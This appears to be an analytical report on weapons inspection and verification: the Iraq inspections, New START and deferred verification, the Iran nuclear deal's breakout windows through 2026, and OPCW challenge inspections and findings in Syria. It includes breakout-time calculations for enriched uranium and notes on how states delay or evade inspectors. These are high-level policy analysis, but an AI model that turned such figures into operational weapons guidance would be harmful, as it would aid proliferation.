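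Coe and Vaynman have good evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether a request for access would endanger the regime, and nearly all the obstructed visits were to palaces and security sites. The trade-off may also explain why the IAEA reported better cooperation than UNSCOM in 1998. But Iraq had also disclosed more about its nuclear programme after Kamel's defection, so the IAEA had fewer questions left.

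The trade-off explains the early years less well, because until 1995 Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme and so had an ordinary reason to deceive inspectors. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's earlier lies then trapped it. Further admissions made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. By 2002, admitting past deception would have strengthened the case for war. Saddam also had trouble getting his subordinates to cooperate with the inspectors.

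Even genuine cooperation could look suspicious. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell cited an intercepted Iraqi order to remove references to nerve agents as proof of obstruction. A later Pentagon study concluded that he had misread an attempt to clear away the remains of old programmes (Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*).

Coe and Vaynman reject the widely held explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, citing research that found no evidence for it and plenty against it. Saddam may also have misjudged the Americans. A former inspector's account in The Foreign Service Journal suggests he thought they must already know that his weapons were gone.

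Coe and Vaynman claim that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq could have accepted them however intrusive they were, and there would have been no war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group established, at modest cost, whether Iraq had the weapons. However, the group worked in an occupied country whose old rulers could no longer punish witnesses. Inspectors with the same access under Saddam might have found no weapons and still failed to convince Washington that none existed.

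Whether that would have prevented the war also depends on why the United States invaded. Debs and Monteiro think it acted mainly to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. In that case, earlier and more convincing evidence might have mattered a great deal. But Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, describes a rival school of historians who believe the main aim was to preserve and extend American dominance. If they are right, better inspections would have removed an argument for the war but might not have prevented it.

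In 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But the inspected state has to believe that no foreign intelligence service has penetrated the inspectorate, which became harder after UNSCOM.

### When satellites are enough

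The trade-off is milder for some weapons than for others. Daley describes how Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare weapons by how easily outsiders can distinguish them from civilian equipment and how closely they are tied to civilian industry. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and does not look like anything else, so satellites can count silos without revealing much more. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Inspectors have to enter the plant to find out which, and they may also see a company's secret processes there. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspectorate, although governments also disagreed about biodefence and export controls. Daley places the data centres that train AI between these two cases.

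Missile forces are also easier to monitor because they take years to enlarge. A state has to build the missiles and put them in silos or submarines, so satellites have many chances to see the work even if they miss it on one pass. But a state can load extra warheads onto existing missiles much faster, and satellites cannot see under the nose cone. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) explains that Cold War negotiators avoided this problem by counting each missile as though it carried its maximum load.

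New START, the American–Russian treaty of 2011, counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles. Each side reported the numbers, and inspectors could check them on particular missiles while the warheads stayed under covers. Anderson and McDonald think this closer access was acceptable because the two countries had by then spent more than 20 years learning to host inspections without giving away other secrets.

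New START allowed each side only 18 inspections a year. Suppose ten of these each check the warheads on one randomly chosen missile. If a tenth of the missiles carry too many warheads, the inspectors have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year. If three tenths do, the chance is 97 per cent. A year would be far too slow to catch a state making its first bomb. But the United States and Russia each already had enough weapons to retaliate, so a modest violation would not have given either a decisive advantage. Since the treaty expired in February 2026, neither country can use it to inspect the warheads on the other's missiles, though their satellites can still count the missiles.

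### Leaving the secret sites until last

New START did not limit the warheads in storage, and inspectors would have to enter some of the most secret sites in either country to count them. A proposal called *deferred verification* would postpone these inspections. A state would divide its nuclear programme into a closed part, containing its weapons complex, and an open part, including its civilian industry. It would declare exactly how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the closed part held, but admit essentially no inspectors there. Inspectors in the open part would measure the material that arrived as the state dismantled its weapons. Once the closed part was supposedly empty, they would check its sites and compare the total that had come out with the original declaration.

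Keeping inspectors out of the part of the weapons complex that holds warheads until it is empty would protect weapon designs. It would also remove the need for instruments that can confirm a warhead is real without revealing how it works. But evidence of cheating could take decades to arrive. Anderson and McDonald suggest cutting nuclear stockpiles by perhaps 20 per cent every ten years. If each cut were a fifth of the original stockpile, the closed part would take 50 years to empty, and a state could keep an undeclared reserve there until then. If each cut were a fifth of what remained, about a third of the stockpile would still be there after 50 years.

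Inspectors might find a false declaration sooner by examining old reactors in the open part for physical traces of how much plutonium they had made. But these estimates have margins of error, and a small reserve could fall within them. The state might also try to move its reserve to a hidden site before the final check. Radiation detectors around the closed part could make this riskier, and unusually heavy shielding might reveal a shipment.

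A long delay in inspecting a closed site may be tolerable while the United States and Russia each have thousands of weapons, because an extra dozen at the site would make little difference between them. But the final inspection would have to come before the other states gave up their last weapons. Deferred verification would not suit a state that has promised never to build a bomb, because that state could turn material from a closed site into a first weapon within weeks.

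## Did inspections in Iran stay ahead of a breakout?

Iran promised never to build a bomb when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but by 2015 it had enough centrifuges and enriched uranium to break that promise quickly. In July of that year it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The negotiators chose limits meant to keep Iran about a year away from producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, a period known as the breakout window.

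### How the deal made a year

For ten years Iran could run no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, at its main enrichment plant at Natanz. For 15 years it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. Iran also had to stop enriching uranium at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain.

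The separative-work formulas show why the deal needed to limit both centrifuges and the stockpile. The table assumes that an IR-1 produces 0.9 SWU a year, that Iran leaves tails at 0.3 per cent, and that it makes up any shortage of enriched feed with natural uranium.

| Centrifuges | Stock of uranium at 3.67% | Time to make one significant quantity at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 | 203 kg | 354 days |
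| 5,060 | 740 kg or more | 154 days |
| 15,180 | 203 kg | 118 days |
| 15,180 | 740 kg or more | 51 days |

The third row also points to a weakness in the deal. The cap on centrifuges would have ended five years before the cap on the stockpile. If Iran had then tripled its capacity, as the deal would have allowed, the window would have shrunk to about four months.

The negotiators closed the plutonium route more firmly. Iran agreed to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak, send its spent fuel abroad, and do no reprocessing for 15 years. The design figures in the deal imply that each load of fuel would contain about 1.1 kg of plutonium after about 250 days in the reactor. At that rate, producing a significant quantity would take about five years.

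The deal also kept the detection delay short at known plants. Inspectors could visit Natanz every day if they asked, instruments could measure enrichment as the gas flowed, and electronic seals could signal tampering. Iran's surplus centrifuges were stored at Natanz under continuous monitoring. Iran could have shortened the breakout time by reinstalling them, but inspectors would have noticed their removal from storage almost at once. Other countries would therefore have had most of the year to respond to a breakout at Natanz.

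To cheat at a hidden plant, Iran would have needed uranium and centrifuges that the IAEA did not know about. The deal let inspectors follow Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the main parts of its centrifuge rotors for 20. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of checking the deal and applying Iran's additional protocol at €10.4 million a year.

### Was 24 days too long?

If the IAEA suspected a hidden site, it could seek access under the additional protocol, which Iran agreed to apply. The protocol has no deadline for settling disputes, but the deal added one. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the deal's eight members had seven days to decide what Iran must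 do, and Iran had three days to do it.

A decision needed five votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had one each, so Iran could not block a decision even with Russian and Chinese support.

Critics had wanted inspectors to get in much faster. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* notes that experts from both American parties had called for "anytime/anywhere" access. The outline of the deal, announced in April 2015, seemed to promise nearly that, but the final text let Iran negotiate before granting access.

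Supporters such as the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), an advocacy group, replied that Iran could not scrub or pave away the traces of nuclear material in 24 days. NIAC also noted that the Joint Commission could decide on its first day, which would cut the total to 18 days.

The uranium particles that inspectors later found at undeclared places in Iran support the point about traces. But the deal also prohibited work that need not involve uranium, such as simulating a nuclear explosion on a computer or developing certain detonation systems and high-speed X-ray cameras. Staff could wipe a computer in an afternoon, and 24 days might be enough to empty a test site or a workshop that made centrifuge parts. NIAC treated non-nuclear work as a separate question. That is reasonable for the one-year window, since a weapon design is useless without fissile material, but the critics still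 have a valid objection about evidence of weapons research.

A hidden enrichment plant could also keep running during the dispute. In 24 days, a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year does about 330 SWU, or 6 per cent of the work needed to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium, so the other governments would lose little by waiting. But if the plant started from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent, it could make enough material for five bombs in the same time. The 24-day process was therefore tolerable only while Iran kept to the limits on enrichment and stockpiles.

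The process also started late, because a formal request for access came only after questions and answers for which the deal set no time limit. Laboratories then needed time to analyse any samples.

### From a year to twelve days

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. The withdrawal also removed one of the five Western votes on the Joint Commission. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another, and in April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

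Iran cut the inspectors' access in the same period. In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It also stopped supplying early design information about new nuclear plants. For a time Iran let the cameras installed under the deal keep recording but withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras.

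Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under Iran's basic safeguards agreement and count the uranium there, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making or where it was sending them. They were inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran would have needed about 12 months to produce one bomb's worth of material in 2018 and now needed about 12 days. Inspectors at the plants might still have discovered a breakout a day or two after it began, but that would have left little time for any response except a military strike already planned. The deal's own penalty, a "snapback" of UN sanctions, took 30 days from the first notice.

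### The particles at Fordow

An inspection at Fordow in January 2023 shows how long evidence can take to arrive. Iran had resumed enrichment there and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. On 21 January inspectors arrived unannounced and saw that Iran had connected two cascades in a way it had not declared. They took samples from the equipment the next day, and a laboratory later found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent.

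| Event | Date | Days after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors notice the changed connections | 21 January 2023 | −1 |
| Inspectors take samples | 22 January | 0 |
| The press reports the result | 19 February | 28 |
| The IAEA reports it to the Board | 28 February | 37 |
| The IAEA tells the Board it has no further questions | 31 May | 129 |

By Kahl's estimate, Iran could have produced three bombs' worth of material, one after another, between the sampling and the first report to the Board. The visual check took less than a day. If inspectors had relied only on laboratory analysis, Iran could have finished a breakout before they had any evidence of it.

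However, the particles did not show that a breakout had begun. Iran said that enrichment levels had fluctuated unintentionally, perhaps when it started making 60 per cent uranium at Fordow in November 2022, and the IAEA eventually found its information consistent with that explanation. A brief fluctuation can produce a few particles, but a bomb needs kilograms, which inspectors would look for by weighing the cylinders of gas and measuring their enrichment on the spot. This is much faster than waiting for a laboratory. The 37 days at Fordow are therefore a fair measure of how fast sampling works, but it would be misleading to apply them to every kind of inspection.

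The delay over particles found at undeclared sites was much longer. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The physical evidence had survived, but the IAEA spent years waiting for credible explanations.

### The strikes and the loss of access

On the day of the Board's finding, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*). If Iran had still been supplying early design information, the IAEA would have learned of the plant when Iran decided to build it.

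The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA had stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran then let inspectors into its Bushehr nuclear power station and several undamaged sites in Tehran, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran did not let them into the bombed plants. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, which returned at the end of September. Under the timetable SIPRI describes, the 2015 nuclear deal would otherwise have reached its "Termination Day" about three weeks later. On 20 November the IAEA's Board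 demanded an account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks between Washington and Tehran. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The IAEA stopped inspecting again. It returned to Bushehr at the start of June, but the three units there are only three of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities.

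Inspectors seemed to have a chance to return after 17 June, when Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on ending the war. It provided for a final agreement on what to do with the enriched uranium, including diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said the memorandum required Iran to admit inspectors, but Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until the final agreement (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

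| | Under the 2015 deal | February 2021 to June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout window | About a year | Shrinking to 12 days or less | Unknown |
| Enrichment plants | Daily access on request | Frequent visits | No access |
| Centrifuge workshops | Monitoring of rotor production | No access | No access |
| Suspected undeclared sites | Disputes limited to 24 days | No access under the protocol | No access |

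The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after it found the breach. In 1993, it found North Korea in breach and referred it on the same day. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) defends the delay as a series of chances for Iran to cooperate, but concedes that waiting achieved nothing.

### Where is the uranium?

The IAEA last estimated Iran's most dangerous material, uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, at 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's reports and how the plants had been running. Those 8 kg contain less than a fifth of a significant quantity, so the estimate for that day was very good.

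This figure is not an estimate of what Iran has now. The IAEA says it cannot provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. News reports sometimes treat the figure as current, as in an Associated Press story carried by Castanet in November 2025, which said that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of this size.

By the IAEA's measure, Iran's 440.9 kg of enriched uranium is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February 2026 that the agency and Western powers believed most of it was intact, and that diplomats thought much of it had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that it had not moved.

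The IAEA has had to rely on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen vehicles regularly driving around the entrance to the tunnels and asked to check the uranium inside, but Iran refused. Satellite images cannot show whether a vehicle is carrying cylinders of uranium or rubble.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. This would have set Iran back by years if it had to start again from natural uranium. But if it has recovered 50 kg of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent and has 200 working centrifuges of 5 SWU each in a hidden hall, it could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about 23 days. The same machines would need more than five years if they started from natural uranium.

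Nobody outside Iran can say whether such a hall exists, because inspectors have not seen the centrifuge workshops since February 2021. The plant Iran declared at Isfahan is an obvious candidate. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about the plant and does not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says the attacks hit the plant too.

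Grossi said in October 2026 that he had no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its bombed plants. But in late November the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported that Iran was rapidly building an underground facility between Isfahan and another site, Pickaxe Mountain. The institute did not know what the facility was for but said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose (Report's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026)).

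### The position in November 2026

The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. Grossi's latest report to the Board is dated 13 November 2026, 17 months after the first strikes. A Persian version published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes inspections at Bushehr in September and October and no access anywhere else. Grossi wrote that the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. Tabnak correctly points out that this does not prove a diversion, but the Board can act without proof.

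Since October the two sides have argued mainly over the terms for inspectors to return. On 27 October Grossi suggested to the Security Council that a revised Cairo agreement could help, and said that the IAEA was ready to consider Iran's legitimate security concerns. A week later Iran wrote to the agency that Trump's threats of further attacks made normal inspections impossible. In mid-November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged plants until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. On 29 November the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand access to the attacked sites unless it condemned the attacks (Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026)).

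The United States, Britain, France and Germany blame Iran alone for the halt in inspections. They told the IAEA Board that there is "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). This may be true of access to the buildings, but Iran objects to what might follow an inspection.

### Did verification fail, or did politics overtake it?

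For declared uranium, the inspections worked until the bombing stopped them. Inspectors knew the size and enrichment level of Iran's stockpile, and they reported its growth for years. In this respect the failure was political. The United States withdrew from a deal that kept Iran a year away from a breakout, although Iran was complying with it. Iran chose to respond by enriching to 60 per cent, and the other parties could not persuade either country to reverse its decision.

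Verification of undeclared work was failing well before June 2025. The IAEA could not count Iran's centrifuges, could not use complementary access, and learned of an enrichment plant only a day before the war. The failure was partly political, since Iran withdrew access in response to American sanctions, but it still left a gap in the evidence. An "anytime/anywhere" clause would hardly have prevented this, because Iran could have stopped honouring it in 2021 as easily as it stopped honouring the others.

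It is harder to say whether better inspections would have prevented the attacks. The IAEA had not reported that Iran was breaking out when Israel struck. A government that thinks it has only 12 days to stop a bomb may attack because of what the other side could do, without waiting for inspectors to report a breakout, so even prompt and accurate evidence has less influence on its decision. If the window had been a year, Israel and the United States would have had much less reason to act before the evidence arrived.

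The attacks also made Iran's fear of inspectors easier to understand. Twice within nine months, strikes followed soon after IAEA findings. The timing does not show that inspectors helped choose targets, but Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the strikes. An inspector who finds the uranium enriched to 60 per cent today will also establish where to bomb it. A promise of confidentiality may not reassure Iran, especially since the US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

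This is an unusually severe form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. Iran risks losing the uranium in an air strike if it discloses the location, but keeping it secret gives its enemies a reason to assume the worst. Diluting the uranium, as the June memorandum proposed, would ease both problems. Producing one bomb's worth of material from 5 per cent uranium would take about 1,540 SWU instead of 62, and the stockpile would be a much less urgent target. But inspectors would have to be there to confirm the dilution, so Iran would have to show them the uranium while it was still an urgent target.

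## How do access and speed work in chemical weapons inspection?

Nuclear inspectors can schedule inspections around the time a state needs to turn uranium or plutonium into a bomb, but chemical inspectors have no comparable figure. A state can make chemical weapons from ordinary industrial goods, sometimes in an existing factory, and small amounts can kill many people.

Chlorine allows the fastest breakout. Waterworks use it as a disinfectant, and Syrian forces dropped cylinders of it from helicopters. A state with a chlorine supply and a helicopter could break out within hours. Nerve agents such as sarin are harder to make because they require particular ingredients, corrosion-resistant equipment, and protection for the workers. But some pesticide plants already have much of this, and how fast a state could convert one depends partly on how much danger it will accept for its staff.

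The time also depends on how much agent the state wants. UN investigators estimated that one type of rocket used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, could hold about 56 litres, or roughly 60 kg, of sarin. A converted plant that made 100 kg a day could fill ten such rockets in six days, but it would need more than eight years to make 300 tonnes for a long war.

### Declarations and routine inspections

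Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon if its owner intends to use it as one, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling bombs. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The treaty also covers civilian industry, and sorts the most relevant chemicals into three *schedules*. Schedule 1 contains sarin, mustard gas and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A state may hold no more than a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and certain inks. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene,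 which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. States must also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because a state might be able to convert such plants to make weapons.

The table gives the rules for routine inspections of civilian plants, from the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| Type of plant | Declare if yearly amount exceeds | Minimum notice | Normal maximum length |
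|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Each plant site in these groups may receive at most two such inspections a year. Even if both come at random times and each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising illegal production, the chance of catching a six-day run is about 3 per cent. Five days' notice reduces it to about 0.5 per cent. Inspectors can find undeclared equipment during routine inspections, but these are far too infrequent to catch a short burst of production.

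### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in that state's territory, declared or not (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). The accused state has no right to refuse, whereas a special inspection under nuclear safeguards needs the state's consent.

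The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. It has 12 hours to do so and needs a three-quarters majority of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, any nine of the other 39 members can block a decision to stop the inspection by not voting for it.

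The accuser can withhold the exact location until the OPCW must give the accused state its 12 hours' notice. The timetable below follows the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. It assumes the site is undeclared, the inspectors land as soon as the notice expires, and the state then uses all the time it is allowed.

| Hours after notice | Event |
|---|---|
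| 0 | The state learns which site the inspectors want to visit |
| 12 | The inspectors arrive in the country |
| 24 | The state must start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | Deadline for the state to accept the requested boundary or propose another |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the boundary and start watching the exits |
| 120 | The inspectors enter |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

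Most of the delay comes from negotiating the boundary of the inspection area. The inspected state may propose a wider boundary than the accuser requested, and the two sides can argue about it for up to 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site. If they do not agree, the inspected state's boundary stands, but the state must still grant access within the area the accuser requested.

At a declared chemical plant, inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours of landing and enter after a briefing of at most three hours. They could therefore be inside 39 hours after notice, compared with five days at an undeclared site, where a violator is more likely to hide its work.

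A violator could use those five days to remove evidence. For the first 24 hours nobody has to record what leaves the site, and for the next 24 the state may keep the record itself. Once the inspectors are at the boundary, they can photograph and search departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. A scientist could drive home with a hard disk or a flask of nerve agent. A production line would be much harder to remove, and while the inspectors wait, they can look for traces of one by taking air, soil and wipe samples in a 50-metre band outside the boundary.

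Inside the site, the state can insist on managed access, as it can under the nuclear additional protocol. It may limit laboratory tests to detecting scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, and it may let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which they choose. If one of a site's 20 buildings contains illegal work, inspectors who pick five at random have a 25 per cent chance of including it. The state must make every reasonable effort to show that the places it keeps closed are not used for banned work, but it can do this without opening them fully.

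The inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their headquarters. If both sides use all the time they are allowed, this report arrives eleven and a half days after notice, plus the inspectors' travel time home. The final report is due 30 days after the inspection ends. The Executive Council must consider it at once but has no deadline for deciding whether the state broke the treaty.

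### Why has nobody asked for one?

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called the challenge inspection the Convention's most significant provision. No member has ever requested one.

The threat of inspection did not deter Syria, which used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat alone may be enough to deter other states, but this is hard to test because a deterred violation leaves no trace.

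A more plausible reason is that the accuser has a lot to lose. It has to identify a site and explain its suspicions, which may reveal an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state has cleaned the site, that state can claim vindication. The Council may also decide that the accuser abused the procedure and consider charging it some of the cost.

Accusers may also fear retaliation. A country with many secret military sites has reason not to request a challenge inspection if the other state might request one in return. The United States has accused other members of violations, and Cuba has accused the United States of violating the treaty at Guantanamo Bay, but neither has requested an inspection. A member can instead ask for clarification, which the other state must provide within ten days. This is less provocative, but some officials and analysts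 fear that challenge inspections will stop deterring violations after going unused for so long.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. A chemical attack hit the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April, and on 14 April the allies bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, so they evidently could have named locations to inspect. The OPCW had inspected one of the sites, a research centre at Barzah, in 2017 and had reported nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations.

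However, a challenge inspection would have taken longer than the allies were willing to wait. If the OPCW had notified Syria on 8 April, Syria could have kept the inspectors out until 13 April, and their preliminary report might not have arrived before 19 April. If the allies mainly wanted to punish Syria, waiting a few more days would have done them little harm and might have given them better evidence. Waiting would have been riskier if they expected another attack within days.

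The OPCW also had access to Syria through a Fact-Finding Mission, which its director-general set up in 2014, with Syria's agreement, to investigate reported attacks. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that the mission followed the treaty's method for investigating alleged use where circumstances allowed, so governments could get some answers without making a formal challenge.

### What Syria declared and what it kept

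The Ghouta attack on 21 August 2013 killed an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Convention on 14 September to avert them. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents (Defence24, *Assad's chemical legacy*). International teams removed the declared chemicals in 2014, during a civil war, and other countries oversaw their destruction.

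This greatly reduced what Syria could use, but Syria could remain dangerous by hiding a small amount. For example, 1.3 tonnes of sarin, or 0.1 per cent of 1,300 tonnes, would fill about 20 rockets of the type used at Ghouta.

OPCW inspectors soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. They have raised 26 issues since 2014 but had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

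Syria's later attacks were stronger evidence that it had kept some weapons. OPCW investigators found that it had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017, and the Executive Council concluded from this that Syria had not declared and destroyed its whole stock (HSToday). But the Council did not decide this until July 2020. It gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty.

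### From attack to finding

At Ghouta and Douma, governments acted before the inspectors had published their findings.

| | Ghouta | Douma |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 21 August 2013 | 7 April 2018 |
| Inspectors first reach the area | 26 August, day 5 | 21 April, day 14 |
| Main response | Syria joins the treaty under threat of strikes, day 24 | Air strikes, day 7 |
| Inspectors' finding on use | 16 September, day 26 | 1 March 2019, day 328 |
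| Investigators name the attacker | Outside their mandate | 27 January 2023, day 1,756 |

The inspectors reached Ghouta quickly because they were already in Damascus to investigate earlier reports. They still needed five days to arrange a trip across the front line, and a sniper fired on their convoy. An AFP photograph in *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (Massoud, 2026) shows one of them collecting samples on 29 August. Their report confirmed that sarin had killed people there, but it came two days after Syria had joined the treaty. The United States had relied on its own intelligence when it threatened to attack.

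The Syrian government and its Russian allies controlled Douma by the time the inspectors arrived in Syria. A UN security team came under fire on 18 April, which delayed the inspectors further. A photograph in Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) shows OPCW labels inside a damaged house on 23 April. The inspectors eventually found reasonable grounds to believe that the weapon was chlorine, and a separate OPCW team later blamed the Syrian air force. Syria and Russia said the attack had been staged, and two former OPCW inspectors also disputed the findings, but the OPCW stood by its conclusions.

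### How long does the evidence last?

Delay matters less for some kinds of evidence than for others. If a chemical loses half its remaining quantity every h days, a laboratory can detect it for

h × log₂(starting amount / smallest detectable amount).

Suppose a chemical on a wall has a half-life of two days, and a laboratory can detect one per cent of the original amount. The chemical would be detectable for 13.3 days. Inspectors who arrived after five days, as at Ghouta, would find 18 per cent of it left. Those who arrived after 14 days, as at Douma, would just miss it. More sensitive laboratories can make up for slow access, since a hundredfold improvement would make the chemical detectable for 26.6 days.

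This formula assumes a constant rate of decay, but heat, rain and the surface all affect that rate. Inspectors can also look for what a chemical leaves behind. Sarin breaks down quickly in water, but one of its breakdown products lasts much longer and is distinctive enough to identify sarin. That product slowly turns into another, which lasts longer still but can also come from other nerve agents. Blood from survivors can show exposure to a nerve agent for weeks afterward.

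Chlorine use is harder to prove because the gas disperses within hours and household bleach can leave some of the same compounds. Investigators therefore rely more on gas cylinders, damage to buildings, witnesses and medical records. Cylinders remain after the gas disperses, but someone can move them before the investigators arrive, so investigators also have to establish how the cylinders got there.

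Chemicals can survive much longer in a container. In August 2025 inspectors sampled deteriorated barrels buried in Syria and found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. Four more samples from the barrels, taken on 11 January 2026, contained a second agent. The OPCW gave Syria a summary of those results on 11 May, four months later. The Ghouta investigators published their laboratory results within three weeks of taking samples, so analysis need not take months when the case is urgent.

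### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. In March and April 2025 they visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus (Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025)). The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 sites were connected with chemical weapons, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared.

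In May 2026, inspectors made the most important discovery, finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites. Syria put the number at more than 70 and also reported ingredients for sarin. According to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026), some of the bombs were of the type Syrian forces used in the 2017 sarin attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In June the government declared another chemical weapons production plant.

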